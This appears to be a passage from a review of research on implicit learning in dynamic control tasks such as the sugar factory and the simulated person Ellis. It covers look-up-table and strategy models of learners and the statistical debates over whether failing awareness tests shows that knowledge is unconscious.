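| 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | at 7, enter 8 |

She now has entries for four of the twelve possible outputs, and all four agree with the halfway rule, so near the target she behaves just like someone who knows the rule. She always hits the target from 7 or 9, and hits it two times in three from 6 or 10. She has no entry for 8, but the entry for either 7 or 9 works there too. Entering 8, as she would at 7, gives 8 before noise, and entering 9, as she would at 9, gives 10.

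The table works less well when output is far from any of its entries. If output falls to 3, she uses the nearest entry, the one for 6, and enters 8 workers, which sends output up to the limit of 12. The nearest entry is then the one for 10, so she enters 9, and output drops to about 6. After two misses, she has an output that her table covers. Someone using the halfway rule would have entered 6 workers at the start and probably avoided both misses.

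Noise also makes some entries in the table unreliable, because a poor choice sometimes succeeds by luck. Fum and Stocco calculate that when the manager repeats a response that once produced exactly the target output, it has a 78 percent chance of scoring a hit.

### Old situations and new ones

A manager with a look-up table should be able to say what to do next in a given situation, even if she cannot predict what the factory will do. Berry (1984, 1991) tested this by giving people who had practised the task recent values of the workforce and output, and asking what workforce size would bring output to the target. They had made this same decision on every trial, yet Dienes and Berry report that their answers were no better than chance.

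Marescaux, Luc and Karnas (1989) found a likely reason. Their participants managed the sugar factory for two sets of thirty trials and then answered questions such as what to do if they had just employed 400 workers and output was 8,000 tons. The questions used either situations from the participant's own history or random combinations, and either kept the old target or set a new one. People did best when both the situation and the target were familiar, and they did poorly on the random situations, as Berry's participants had. When shown situations they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57 percent of the time.

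That figure is hard to interpret alone. Someone choosing evenly among twelve numbers would repeat herself about 8 percent of the time, but people favour certain numbers, and a manager who always enters 9 will match her earlier responses every time without remembering anything. In a 1995 study, Dienes and Fahey therefore compared situations where a person had succeeded with those where she had failed. A fixed habit would produce equal repetition in both. According to Taatgen and Wallach, people repeated their successful responses more often than their unsuccessful ones, which they repeated at close to the rate expected from their general preferences.

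Dienes and Fahey also found that people performed at chance in situations they had not met during training. Practice had taught them nothing they could apply to the factory in general. They treated outputs one step apart as the same, so what they had learned for an output of 7 also helped with 6 or 8, but was of little use beyond that.

In a second experiment, 48 people interacted with a simulated person called Ellis and had to keep him Polite. Half used the unlagged version and half used the lagged one, in which he reacts a turn late. They then chose replies in isolated situations. The figures below are averages of those Dienes and Fahey published in 1998.

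| | Situations met in training (correct) | New situations (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Lagged Ellis | 54% | 32% |
| Unlagged Ellis | 72% | 51% |

In new situations, people did no better with the lagged Ellis than they would have without any learning. They did do better with the unlagged Ellis, where random choices would have been right a quarter of the time because three of the twelve replies counted as correct. Dienes and Fahey concluded that people had learned general rules for the unlagged Ellis. But those rules cannot have been complete, because a participant who fully understood him could have answered Friendly every time and always been right. People also did about 22 percentage points better in familiar situations than in new ones, in both versions. These figures support Dienes and Fahey's suggestion that people might learn the unlagged version partly through rules and partly through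 a table.

### Whether people remember the situations

A table could consist of conscious memories. A manager who sees an output of 7,000 tons might remember hiring 800 workers the last time this happened and hire 800 again. She could then explain her choice by describing the earlier trial. Or the number 800 may come to mind the way the next word of a familiar song does.

In Dienes and Fahey's 1998 study, twenty volunteers managed the sugar factory for two blocks of forty trials while a computer recorded every level of output they met. They then saw all twelve levels twice, in random order. In the control task, they entered the workforce they thought would bring output to the target, without finding out whether they were right. In the recognition task, they said whether they remembered seeing the level during training. Half did the control task first and half the recognition task, and the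 order made no difference.

They chose a correct workforce for 26% of the old levels and 7% of the new ones. Random entries hit the target about 12% of the time, so they did no better than guessing on new levels. They did about twice as well as guessing on old levels but still got most of them wrong, so the tables they had built must have been incomplete.

Each participant's own choices determined which levels were new to her, which weakens the comparison between old and new levels. Her usual numbers may work badly for the levels she never reached in eighty trials. Some participants had met all twelve levels, so they could not contribute to the comparison.

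In the recognition task, people judged 64 percent of the levels correctly, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Dienes and Fahey then asked whether people chose the right workforce more often for levels they recognised. They looked at levels to which a person had responded correctly in training, a total of 110 across the group.

| | Right workforce | Wrong workforce |
|---|---|---|
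| Recognised | 29 | 53 |
| Not recognised | 12 | 16 |

People were right about 35 percent of the levels they recognised and, if anything, slightly more of those they did not (43 percent).

People recognised 82 of the 110 levels and chose the right workforce for 41. If the two were statistically independent, people would be equally likely to choose the right workforce whether or not they recognised the level. The chance of doing both would then be the product of the separate chances, so they would be expected to do both for 110 × (82/110) × (41/110), or about 31 levels. They did both for 29.

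This match proves little unless conscious memory would have produced a different number. People get some answers right by luck or through habits they brought with them, and those answers need not go with recognition even if everything they learned was conscious. To allow for this, Dienes and Fahey adapted a model published by Ostergaard in 1992. It takes the success rate on new levels as an estimate of how often people succeed without learning. The rest of their success on old levels must come from learning, and the model assumes that people recognise every level where learning helped them. So

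expected share both right and recognised = (old − new) + new × recognised,

where "old" and "new" are the success rates on old and new levels and "recognised" is the share of old levels that people recognise. For the 110 levels, this gives (0.37 − 0.07) + 0.07 × 0.75, or about 0.35. People relying on conscious memory should therefore have been both right and recognised the level in about 39 cases. The observed 29 is much closer to the 31 that independence predicts.

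These totals only illustrate the method, because combining people's scores can create or hide a relationship. Dienes and Fahey made the calculation separately for each person. On average, the share of levels that a person both recognised and got right differed by only .001 from the share expected under independence, but fell .11 short of Ostergaard's prediction, a statistically significant gap. The gap shrank to .05 but remained significant when they also counted a level as recognised if the person recognised a neighbouring level and had answered it correctly. They found the same independence for both the lagged and the unlagged Ellis, but it means less for the unlagged one, since somebody applying a rule doesn't need to remember past situations.

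The weakest assumption is that a person who consciously uses an entry will also recognize it on the test. People score barely above chance on that test, and their mistakes would hide some of the connection that the model predicts. Another objection is that a single memory store can produce unrelated answers to two questions if people use it differently for each, as Nosofsky's work on categories showed. Someone might say "old" because a level resembles many others she has seen, but choose a workforce by recalling one particular level. Dienes and Fahey looked for signs of this and found none, but they had so few participants that they could easily have missed it.

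Evidence from people with amnesia supports the same conclusion as the recognition results. Squire and Frambach's patients at first controlled the sugar factory as well as other people did, and they are unlikely to have done so by searching their memories for earlier trials. Squire and Frambach also found that practice with the factory did not carry over to the computer person, even though the two tasks use the same equation. A table would explain this, since an entry about workers and tons of sugar does not help someone choose how friendly to be to the computer person.

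### Watching without acting

In Berry (1991), people watched an experimenter control the sugar factory or the computer person and then took over themselves. They did no better than complete beginners. According to Fum and Stocco, watching for two blocks instead of one made no difference. This suggests that learning involves more than storing what happens, since people can do that by watching.

Berry next separated deciding from typing. Some participants told the experimenter which number to enter, while others typed numbers that the experimenter had chosen. When they later did the whole task themselves, both groups did worse than people who had done the whole task from the start. This was odd for the people who had made the decisions, since they had scored as well as anyone in the first set of trials. In a further experiment, people who only made decisions in both sets improved slightly.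 People who did the whole task first could later make decisions alone without doing any worse.

Berry suggested that people who type their choices may also say them silently, and so practise both kinds of response, while people who speak their choices practise only one. On this view, an entry links a situation to a specific action, such as saying "eight" or pressing a key, rather than to the number eight in general. The situation seems less tied to the form in which it is presented. Dienes and Fahey found that people trained on the Ellis task by eye and tested by ear, or the reverse, did as well as people who used the same sense throughout.

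Other researchers have found that people can learn to manage the factory by watching. Taatgen and Wallach divided forty students into pairs. One student in each pair managed the factory for forty trials, while the other pressed a button to see each of the first student's choices and its result. Both then managed the factory for forty trials. In their first twenty trials as managers, the observers averaged 5.0 hits, significantly more than the 3.65 the original managers had averaged in their own first twenty. Over the full forty trials, the observers averaged 9.5 hits and the original managers 10.2, but these similar scores are weak evidence of learning because the original managers had hardly improved from their initial 9.55.

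The observers may have succeeded because they had to press a button to see each trial. Berry acknowledged that she could not control what people did while they watched. Salience may also matter, since she found that watching did help with the unlagged computer person. Taatgen and Wallach describe two studies, both using more transparent systems, in which observers learned more about the rules than people who had practised. The observers controlled the system as well as those who had practised in one study and worse in the other.

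Taatgen and Wallach also asked their students which workforce had taken the factory from one output to another. Both groups answered about 31 percent of the questions correctly when they had seen that change in output before, but only about 21 percent when they had not. Students who answered more questions about familiar changes correctly also tended to control the factory better, with a correlation of .42, while answers about unfamiliar changes were unrelated to control.

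### Simulating the manager

Dienes and Fahey tested whether a table could produce human scores by writing a computer program that managed the factory with one. The program began with entries representing the rules of thumb that people bring to the task, and added an entry each time it succeeded. On each trial, all the entries for similar situations competed, and the fastest determined the response. The program's scores were close to people's, and so was its tendency to repeat successful choices.

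Taatgen and Wallach objected that the program used information people lacked. It stored a response as successful if output came within one step of the target, but participants did not know that a near miss counted. When Dienes and Fahey had it store failures too, it performed worse than people.

Taatgen and Wallach therefore built a different program in ACT-R, a general framework for simulating human thought. It stores every trial, successful or not, as a starting output, a workforce and a result. Suppose output is 2 and the target is 9. The program searches for a stored trial that went from 2 to 9. If there is none, it may use one in which 5 workers took output from 1 to 8. It then enters 5, which gives 8 before noise. Failed trials are useful because a result that missed one target may be close to a later one. The two programs matched Dienes and Fahey's data about equally well, so the argument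 for the second is that it needs fewer special assumptions.

A manager whose memory worked this way could say more about the factory than one who stored only successful responses. From the trial in the example, she could predict that employing 500 workers when output is 1,000 tons will produce about 8,000 tons. But she would still have no equation, and would have to guess about situations too different from those she had seen.

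Fum and Stocco doubt that people rely on stored cases. Their program, also written in ACT-R, has a handful of simple strategies, such as repeating the last choice, repeating it only after a hit, or choosing a number next to the target. It counts how often each strategy succeeds and gradually uses the better ones more. They tested this by changing the target from 9,000 tons to 3,000, or the reverse, between two phases of the task. A good strategy might work for both targets, while a table built for one should be nearly useless for the other.

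| Target in first phase, then second | Hits, first phase | Hits, second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000, then 3,000 | 10.57 | 13.18 |
| 9,000, then 9,000 | 7.26 | 9.26 |
| 3,000, then 9,000 | 9.39 | 8.70 |
| 9,000, then 3,000 | 6.86 | 12.84 |

The lower target is easier, so people should be compared with others who had the same target in the second phase. Those who switched to 3,000 tons scored almost as well as those who had practised with it all along, and those who switched to 9,000 came fairly close to those who had practised with that target. This is very hard to explain with a table that contains only responses that led to the old target. It is less hard to explain with Taatgen and Wallach's program, which would also store the occasions when output reached what later became the new target, although there would be few of these.

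The result also weakens part of the evidence that people learn a table of cases. In a later experiment, Marescaux found that people answered questions about a target of 6,000 tons less well than questions about the 9,000 tons they had practised with, and concluded that they had learned only cases. Fum and Stocco's program produces a difference in the same direction because some targets are harder to hit. But the program's strategies do not obviously explain why, with the target unchanged, people do better on old levels of output than on new ones. Strategies such as repeating the last choice also cannot help someone who is answering isolated questions and has no last choice to repeat.

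Their program also explains why Berry's observers did not learn, since people who only watch never find out which of their own strategies work. By that reasoning, Taatgen and Wallach's observers should not have learned either, but they did. People most likely use both cases and strategies, in proportions that depend on the task. *Approaches to Cognitive Modeling in Dynamic Systems Control* (2017), a review of such programs, describes a radar task in which a program that learned strategies adapted less well to changed conditions than one that stored cases. Fum and Stocco found the opposite with the factory.

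Other programs, such as Slusarz and Sun's model, built in the CLARION framework, include rules that a person could state. The 2017 review describes another, by Schoppek (2002), that explores a small system, forms a representation of its equations and calculates what to enter. According to the review, stored cases cannot easily account for people who work out the causes in a system, and they are useful only when similar situations keep recurring and the results appear quickly.

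Taatgen and Wallach accept that people learn rules that are easy enough to find. They simulated experiments by Anderson and Fincham in which people memorised sentences such as one saying that hockey was played on Saturday at 3 and then on Monday at 1. Each sentence stood for a rule, here that the second game comes two days later and two hours earlier. After three days of practice at working out one game from the other, people took about a fifth longer in the opposite direction. Recalling a stored pair of games should be equally quick both ways, so people must have been using rules that ran in one direction. But some also reported answering from a remembered example on some trials, and the simulation matched people's times only when it included both methods.

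### Having no rule to report

A manager who has only a look-up table cannot state the factory's rule because she does not know it. Some of the people who told Berry and Broadbent that they could not put their method into words may therefore have been describing their knowledge accurately. The manager may also not recall any particular case when asked in general terms how she controls the factory.

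A manager who cannot state the rule can still say what she would do if the experimenter shows her a familiar output. Dienes and Fahey regard the link between situation and response as conscious in this sense. They argue that people do not know why the response seems right, because they do not realise that they have been in the same situation before. A manager who says she is guessing when she enters 800 may therefore have a better answer than she thinks, but be unable to explain how she reached it.

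The table may describe only an early stage of learning. Dienes and Fahey trained people for at most eighty trials, and they expect that with more practice people would learn general rules and might also remember individual situations consciously. This would fit the results of Stanley and colleagues, whose learners gave useful instructions only some time after their performance had improved.

Until then, her lack of a rule is evidence about what she can do. An observer could watch her hits near the target for many trials without seeing any difference from those of someone who understands the factory. The difference appears when output reaches a level she has not met. With the lagged computer person, people had trouble explaining the system and performed at chance in new situations, while with the unlagged one they could explain it and did better than chance. This gives some support to Queloz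 and Beckmann's proposal that people treat a good explanation as a sign that someone will stay competent when conditions change. But the comparison covers only two tasks, one much easier than the other, so the explanations may not account for the difference in performance.

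## Whether failing the questions shows that knowledge cannot be reported

A manager who controls the sugar factory but fails a questionnaire about it may know things she cannot report. She may instead be using knowledge the questions do not cover, such as a look-up table, or she may know some of the answers and fail to produce them. Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, argued that an experimenter must rule out both alternatives before calling knowledge unconscious. They reviewed experiments on many kinds of learning and concluded that none had done so satisfactorily.

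### Two requirements for a test

Shanks and St. John called their two requirements the information criterion and the sensitivity criterion. A test meets the information criterion if it examines the knowledge that improved performance, and the sensitivity criterion if it detects all the relevant knowledge the person is conscious of.

An insensitive test can make conscious knowledge look unconscious. Suppose people have only conscious knowledge, and use the same knowledge to perform a task and to answer questions. If the task picks up faint knowledge that the questions miss, people will score above chance on the task but not on the questions.

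Both problems arise in a well-known experiment that Lewicki and colleagues published in 1987. People looked for a digit on a screen and pressed a button to show which quarter of the screen it was in. The trials came in sets of seven. The digit appeared alone on the first six and among 35 others on the seventh. Its positions on the first, third, fourth and sixth trials together determined where it would be on the seventh. Over 4,608 sets, people became faster at finding the digit on the seventh trial, and they slowed down when the experimenters changed the rules. Nobody could state a rule, or even say which four trials mattered.

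But people could have sped up without knowing a whole rule. Shanks and St. John point out that if the digit was in quarter A on the sixth trial, it was twice as likely to appear in A or D as in B or C on the seventh. Someone who had noticed this could have responded faster, and might have reported it. But Lewicki and colleagues gave credit only for a complete sequence of five positions. They also asked people to recall the sequences without the screen, the keys and the rapid pace of the task, any of which might have jogged their memory.

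Shanks and St. John say the best way to meet the sensitivity criterion is to make the two tests as similar as possible except for the instructions. If people see the same display in both, and one test urges them to use everything they can consciously remember, the other test is unlikely to draw out more conscious knowledge. If people still do better on the other test, that is good evidence of unconscious learning.

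### What the 1984 questionnaire could detect

Berry and Broadbent's questionnaire does not meet the information criterion, because it tested predictions that managers did not need to make. A manager who has learned to enter 8 when output is 6 may not know what would happen if she entered 9.

Buchner and colleagues asked their students in Bonn an open question about how they had approached the task, and five of the 38 wrote that it was important to employ about 900 workers to produce 9,000 tons. The experimenters then simulated 5,000 managers who chose at random between 800, 900 and 1,000 workers. The simulated managers averaged 9.8 hits in thirty trials, slightly more than the real students. If one of the five students worked this way, she had described her method completely, but it would not have helped her answer any of the questions about output.

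The questionnaire probably also lacked sensitivity, since it was brief and people answered it away from the task. But making the questions look more like the task did not help much. Buchner and colleagues presented half of their twelve questions as a series of three inputs and outputs, with a graph like the one on the factory screen. Students answered 2.6 of these six correctly and 2.4 of the six plainer ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The mismatch in content therefore seems the more serious fault.

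When later experimenters asked questions that did match the task, people could often say what workforce to enter in situations they had already handled successfully. The 1984 questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that managers had knowledge they could not report.

The result is still good evidence that people's answers were a poor guide to their skill. Someone deciding whether to leave a manager in charge might ask her what would happen if she hired 300 more people. If she managed well but could not answer, he would underrate her, whether her knowledge was unconscious or of a kind the question did not test.

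### Good managers see less of the factory

The idea of two competing kinds of learning came partly from the finding that the people who controlled Berry and Broadbent's tasks best tended to answer the questions worst. The correlation between hits and correct answers was negative in nine of ten experimental conditions. The ten correlations ranged from .21 to −.80 and averaged −.31. Only one was statistically significant on its own, but the average was also significant.

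Buchner, Funke and Berry proposed a simpler explanation. The factory's twelve possible outputs and twelve possible workforces combine in 144 ways, and each combination leads to a particular next output, before noise. They call these steps transitions, and each question about the factory tests one of them. A good manager keeps output near the target, so she sees the same few transitions repeatedly. For example, while she holds output between 8 and 10 by entering a workforce of 9, she sees only three. A manager whose output swings from 10 to 4 to 12 to 2 sees a new one almost every time, so he hits the target less often but has seen more of the transitions that the questions test.

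They expected this pattern only partway through learning, because someone who has learned nothing will do badly on both tests and someone who has worked out the equation will do well on both.

In the first experiment, the 38 students in Bonn encountered about twenty different transitions in each block of thirty trials. A second experiment, with 81 people, used three blocks of twenty trials and a 24-item questionnaire. Half had the same target throughout, and the others had a new one in each block. The table gives the correlations, with asterisks marking the statistically significant ones.

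| | Transitions seen and hits | Transitions seen and correct answers | Hits and correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, block 1 | −.03 | .28* | .01 |
| First experiment, block 2 | −.40* | .37* | −.10 |
| Second experiment, fixed target | −.47* | .33* | −.21 |
| Second experiment, changing target | −.20 | −.22 | .00 |

In the second block of the first experiment, better managers saw fewer transitions (r = −.40), and people who saw more transitions answered more questions (r = .37), both as predicted. The correlation between hits and answers was negative but not significant, which is roughly what the explanation implies. If transitions were the only link between hits and answers, their correlation would be the product of the other two, or about −.15. A correlation that small is hard to detect with 38 people. It is also only half the average that Berry and Broadbent found, so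 limited experience may explain only part of their result.

The link between experience and answers is also weak. Students correctly answered 56 percent of the questions on transitions they had seen and 39 percent of the others. But the average student had seen only about two of the twelve transitions in the questionnaire, so remembering those could have added less than half a correct answer to her score. Buchner and colleagues suggest that people also answered by comparing a question with similar transitions they remembered. Another possibility is that some students thought harder about the factory, since those who saw more transitions also took longer over each trial.

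Buchner and colleagues used a statistical procedure to look for the pattern they expected in the middle of learning. It sorted the students into two groups according to their hits and their questionnaire scores. The ten students in one group had done either very well or very badly on both, and the correlation between their hits and questionnaire scores was +.61. Among the other 28, it was −.73, and the correlations with the number of transitions were also stronger than in the whole sample.

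This evidence is much weaker than it looks from the size of the figures, because sorting people by two scores can create a correlation between them. Suppose nine managers each have a different combination of 5, 10 or 15 hits and 3, 5 or 7 correct answers, so hits and answers are uncorrelated. If an experimenter sets aside the manager who did worst on both and the one who did best on both, the correlation is −.5 among the remaining seven and +1 for the two set aside.

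Buchner and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure was mostly useful for suggesting ideas. They were reassured that the number of transitions fitted the pattern, since they had not used it to form the groups. But the number of transitions was already related to both hits and answers in the whole sample, so selecting people who scored high on one and low on the other would tend to strengthen those relationships too. The same procedure found no such groups in the second experiment.

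That second experiment was a better test because it changed how much of the factory people saw. People whose target kept changing saw 39.5 different transitions on average, compared with 31.1 for those with a fixed target. According to the explanation, the changing-target group should have answered more questions correctly, but they answered fewer (8.2 against 9.7). Within that group, people did worse on questions about transitions they had seen (27 percent correct) than on the others (38 percent).

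Buchner and colleagues think these people saw too many transitions to remember any of them well. If a person has to see a transition several times before she can recall it, seeing thirty transitions twice each may help her more than seeing forty once or twice. They attribute the odd result for unseen transitions to a few questions that anyone could answer with a simple rule. Before noise, entering 1,200 workers always gives 12,000 tons and entering 100 workers always gives 1,000, whatever the previous output was.

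These explanations are reasonable, but Buchner and colleagues arrived at them after seeing the results. A changing target also made the factory harder to control, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of seeing more. Their explanation for the negative correlations therefore rests on other correlations, all from people with a fixed target. It is enough to show that we can explain why good managers answer badly without assuming two competing kinds of learning. As they point out, it does not apply to other evidence that performance and report can differ, such as the experiments with the lagged computer person.

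### Three standards for calling knowledge implicit

Researchers also disagree about what a person must fail to do before her knowledge counts as implicit. Dienes and Berry distinguish three standards. The easiest to meet requires that she cannot describe the knowledge in a free report. A stricter one requires that she score at chance on cued questions about exactly this knowledge, which is then below an "objective threshold". The third requires that she not know she has the knowledge, even if she can use it to answer the questions. The knowledge is then below a "subjective threshold".

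The two thresholds come from research on subliminal perception by Cheesman and Merikle in 1984. In a task where a person has to say whether an image flashed on a screen, she is below the objective threshold if she says yes equally often whether or not there was an image. She is below the subjective threshold if she insists that she is guessing, even though she is right more often than chance.

There are two ways to test for the subjective threshold, one of which is the guessing criterion. Suppose a manager looks at a series of familiar outputs and each time chooses between two workforces, one of which will reach the target. She says she was only guessing on a hundred of her choices, but 65 of them are right, whereas guessing would get about fifty right. She meets the criterion because she has knowledge that she does not believe she has.

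Another manager gets 70 percent of his choices right and rates his confidence in each one. His ratings average 75 out of 100 whether he is right or wrong. He knows something about the factory but cannot tell which of his choices draw on that knowledge. This satisfies the zero-correlation criterion, under which knowledge is implicit if confidence is unrelated to accuracy. Unlike the first manager, he need not think he is guessing.

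Dienes and Berry use this distinction to answer Shanks and St. John. They agree that well-matched cued questions usually reveal what people have learned, including in control tasks, so there is no convincing evidence of knowledge below an objective threshold. But they argue that knowledge below the subjective threshold is closer to what people ordinarily mean by unconscious knowledge. The subjective threshold is also useful to psychologists if knowledge above it behaves differently from knowledge below it.

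Some experiments with letter strings suggest that failing the questions does show that knowledge cannot be reported. In a 1995 study by Dienes and colleagues, people sorted the strings well above chance even when they believed they were guessing. Some also had to produce random numbers while sorting, which made them less accurate when they had some confidence in their answers, but not when they thought they were guessing. Chan found in 1992 that confidence and accuracy correlated at .54 for people who had looked for rules during training and .20 for those who had only memorised the strings, although both groups sorted equally well.

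The evidence for control tasks was only suggestive. Many participants said they had mainly guessed or relied on intuition, but when Dienes and Berry reviewed the research in 1997, nobody had tested this by collecting confidence ratings for each decision.

Both criteria have weaknesses. The guessing criterion depends on what people mean by "guess", and someone who is 60 percent sure may choose that word because the next option on the scale is "fairly confident". Her guesses will then beat chance even though she knew they might. The zero-correlation criterion requires finding no relationship between confidence and accuracy, and noise in either measure can hide one. Researchers still use both criteria, for example in *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition*, a study of how people learn tone changes in an unfamiliar language.

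Defenders of unconscious learning can object that a person may choose the right answer to a cued question because it feels right, so a good score does not show that she was conscious of what she knew. Shanks and St. John replied that experimenters would then have to stop using such questions to measure conscious knowledge and go back to verbal reports, which are too insensitive to settle the issue.

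The same argument applies to research on visual search. In one task, a distracting item appears more often in one part of the screen, and people learn to ignore it there. Many researchers concluded that this learning was unconscious because people could not identify the location afterwards. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious* reports that people can identify it, though possibly by gut feeling. But if gut feeling can produce correct answers, failing to identify the location is not evidence that people lacked conscious knowledge, so it does not support the original conclusion.

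### The case for two learning systems

Hayes and Broadbent used experiments with a reversed rule to look for two kinds of learning without relying on questions. They reasoned that the selective, effortful mode depends on working memory, the small amount of information a person can keep in mind at once. A second task that fills working memory should therefore disrupt that mode but leave the passive one unaffected, or even improve it by removing interference.

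Their results seemed to support this. One group practised for thirty trials with the unlagged computer person and the other for fifty with the lagged one, which brought both to about the same level. The experimenters then reversed the rule. When people also had to produce random letters or digits, the unlagged group coped worse with the reversal than the lagged group, instead of better.

Shanks and St. John considered this the only study that had come close to demonstrating two separate systems. An insensitive test can easily hide an effect, but it is much less likely to reverse one.

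Green and Shanks, however, ran five experiments on the same two tasks and found no convincing support for two systems. Shanks and St. John say the change of rule was about equally disruptive in both versions, with or without the second task, while Dienes and Berry report an advantage for the unlagged group. On either account, the second task did not reverse the order.

Green and Shanks suspected that Hayes and Broadbent had included people who had learned very little before the rule changed. Someone who never learned the old rule has nothing to unlearn, so the change cannot hurt her performance much. A group with more of these people would seem to cope better with the change.

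The failure removed the best evidence for two systems, but it did not show that there is only one. Dienes and Berry note that people may learn the unlagged task partly through the implicit system, and that this system could also learn it more easily than the lagged one. Comparing the two tasks would then be a poor way to separate the systems. They suggest testing whether doing a second task at the same time affects confident choices more than guesses, as it does with letter strings.

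### When weak tests make people look unaware

More recent criticism has focused on statistics. To show that people have learned something unconsciously, researchers usually need to find that people perform above chance on the task but not on a test of awareness. Small experiments can easily fail to detect awareness even when people have it.

Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks (2015), in *Underpowered samples, false negatives, and unconscious learning*, measured how often this happens in one popular task. People look for a letter T among Ls, and some displays are repeated. They gradually become faster on the repeated displays than on new ones, but at the end they often seem unable to tell which displays were repeated. Vadillo and colleagues collected 73 studies containing 181 statistical tests of awareness.

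About 21.5 percent of those tests found a significant sign of awareness, whereas only about 5 percent would have if people had known nothing. Two thirds of the results were at least slightly above chance. Vadillo and colleagues found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations where they could calculate it. The typical study had 16 participants, which gives it about a 21 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. An 80 percent chance would require 84 participants.

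Significant results were more common in studies that asked more test questions. If journals had inflated the share of positive tests by preferring to publish significant results, most of those results should have come from small studies with few questions, because their results vary most by luck. When Vadillo and colleagues pooled only the studies that had found no significant awareness, they still found a small amount of awareness, 0.16 standard deviations.

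Such faint awareness could still account for the large gains in speed. Researchers measure speed over hundreds of trials but awareness with a few dozen questions at most, so awareness is harder to detect. Suppose someone recognises two of twelve repeated displays and guesses about everything else. She will call about 58 percent of the repeated displays familiar, and 50 percent of the new ones. A short test will often miss that difference, even though she is fully conscious of the two displays she knows.

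Vadillo and colleagues did not show that the learning was always conscious. They also weighed the evidence for awareness against the evidence for its absence. More than half of the results leaned towards absence, but none did so strongly, while some gave strong evidence of awareness. *Unconscious or underpowered* raises the same concern about another visual search task, in which people learn where a target is most likely to appear.

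### Choosing the people who seem unaware

A researcher might try to avoid the problem by studying only the people who scored at chance or below on the awareness test. If they have still learned the task, it is tempting to conclude that they learned it unconsciously. Vadillo and colleagues simulated 1,000 people to show why this does not follow. Each person had a single amount of knowledge, which determined both scores:

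gain in speed (milliseconds) = 100 × knowledge + 30 × noise

awareness score = 0.3 × knowledge + noise.

In the simulation, knowledge averaged 1, and each score had independent noise averaging 0. The whole group was 100 milliseconds faster with repeated displays. Those with awareness scores of zero or below were still about 70 milliseconds faster, although the simulation included no unconscious knowledge. Most of them had low awareness scores because of noise.

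How far a low score misleads depends on the test's reliability. A standard formula gives the best estimate of a person's true score:

estimated true score = reliability × observed score + (1 − reliability) × group average.

Suppose a group averages 60 percent on a test where guessing gives 50, and the test's reliability is 0.25. Someone who scores 50 has an estimated true score of 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 60, or 57.5 percent, so she is probably aware even though she scored at chance. If the reliability were zero, the best estimate for everyone would be the group average of 60 percent.

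Awareness measures often have reliabilities near zero. *Kelley’s Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* cites figures from Yaron (2023) for the awareness measures in 18 experiments. Only four had a reliability above 0.7, and half had one that was close to zero or negative.

Researchers still disagree about how much this matters. Shanks warned in 2017 that selecting people by their awareness scores often produces false evidence of unconscious processes. Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin challenged him in 2021, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Yaron accepts that the problem is serious but proposes a statistical method that accounts for it, so researchers can still test for unconscious effects.

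Noise also undermines the argument that learning must be unconscious if people's performance is unrelated to their awareness. Malejka, Vadillo and colleagues critically examine this inference in *Correlation analysis to investigate unconscious mental processes* (2021). Their co-authors include Dienes and Shanks, who had taken opposite sides in the 1990s.

The newest work tries to improve the tests. In *Increasing power for detecting awareness*, Lublinsky, Yaron and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers usually test whether a group's average differs from chance, which can hide what individuals know. Suppose twenty people each answer 100 two-option questions, and ten score 70 percent while the other ten score 30. The average is 50 percent, exactly what guessing would produce. But a person who is guessing will rarely score more than ten points from 50, so all twenty almost certainly knew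 something. Those who scored 30 may have mixed up the response buttons.

Lublinsky and colleagues therefore combine a test of the average with a test of how far individuals deviate from chance in either direction. They applied this and several other tests to 79 published effects from 15 papers on unconscious processing. All the tests gave the same result for 61 of them. In six cases only the new methods detected awareness, and in three they missed awareness that two of the usual methods had detected. Better statistics can help, but they changed the conclusion for only a minority of these effects.

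Other researchers still defend unconscious learning. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* maintains that people can get better at a repeating sequence of movements without being aware of it. Its experiments measured learning with moderate reliability but did not directly test what people knew about the sequence, so they cannot show that the learning was unconscious.

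Experiments on control tasks are open to the same objections. Berry and Broadbent used groups of twelve in 1988. A comparison of two groups that size has only about a one-in-five chance of detecting a true difference of half a standard deviation.

The evidence from free report is more secure because it does not rest on a null result. The rules that people wrote down for the letter strings were less accurate at sorting them than the people themselves had been, and only a minority of McGeorge and Burton's participants reported rules that matched their own performance. Larger samples would give more precise estimates of these gaps between performance and report. The gaps show that some of the knowledge people used was missing from their reports, but not that it was unconscious.

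## Explaining a skill without being able to perform it

Berry and Broadbent's instruction improved people's answers to questions about the task but not their control of it. A questionnaire that misses some of what people know can make a skilled manager look ignorant, but it cannot explain this result. The people they instructed had the knowledge and could report it, so their difficulty must have been in using it to choose a workforce.

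### From a principle to a number

Suppose a manager knows the full equation. To use it, she has to remember it when she chooses, put in the current output and the target, solve for the workforce, and trust the answer even when it goes against common sense. Output is different on the next trial, so she has to start again. The questionnaire only required her to put numbers into the equation and read off the result.

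Noise may also make her lose faith in the equation. Nobody has told her that near misses count as hits, so she counts only exactly 9,000 tons as a success. Whether she aims for 8,000, 9,000 or 10,000 tons, only one of the three equally likely noise values will produce that result. Even if she applies the equation perfectly, it will therefore seem to fail on about twenty trials out of thirty, and she may well abandon it for a hunch.

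### How practice turns facts into procedures

A long-standing theory of skill describes what she still has to learn. The psychologist John Anderson (1993) sets out a version called ACT\*, whose central concept is the production rule, which links a condition to an action. One rule for the factory would be "if output is 12 and the target is 9, enter 10."

On this account, a learner begins with facts she can state, such as an instruction or a worked example. She applies them using general methods, such as solving an equation, which is slow and takes up most of her attention. With practice, she forms production rules that link a situation directly to an action, and eventually she no longer needs to recall the facts. She can therefore explain the task before she can do it well. Later she may do it well but find it hard to explain, because she no longer uses those facts.

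This would explain why instruction helped in 1984 only when people also talked as they worked. People who worked in silence could fall back on common sense instead of applying the explanation they had heard. Talking may have made people who had heard the explanation recall it on each trial and turn it into a number, which is the practice the theory requires. People who talked without instruction had no correct fact to turn into a number.

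Talking may instead have reminded people of the explanation. An experimenter could test this by asking people to stop talking after many trials. They should continue to do well if they had formed production rules, but get worse if they needed the reminder.

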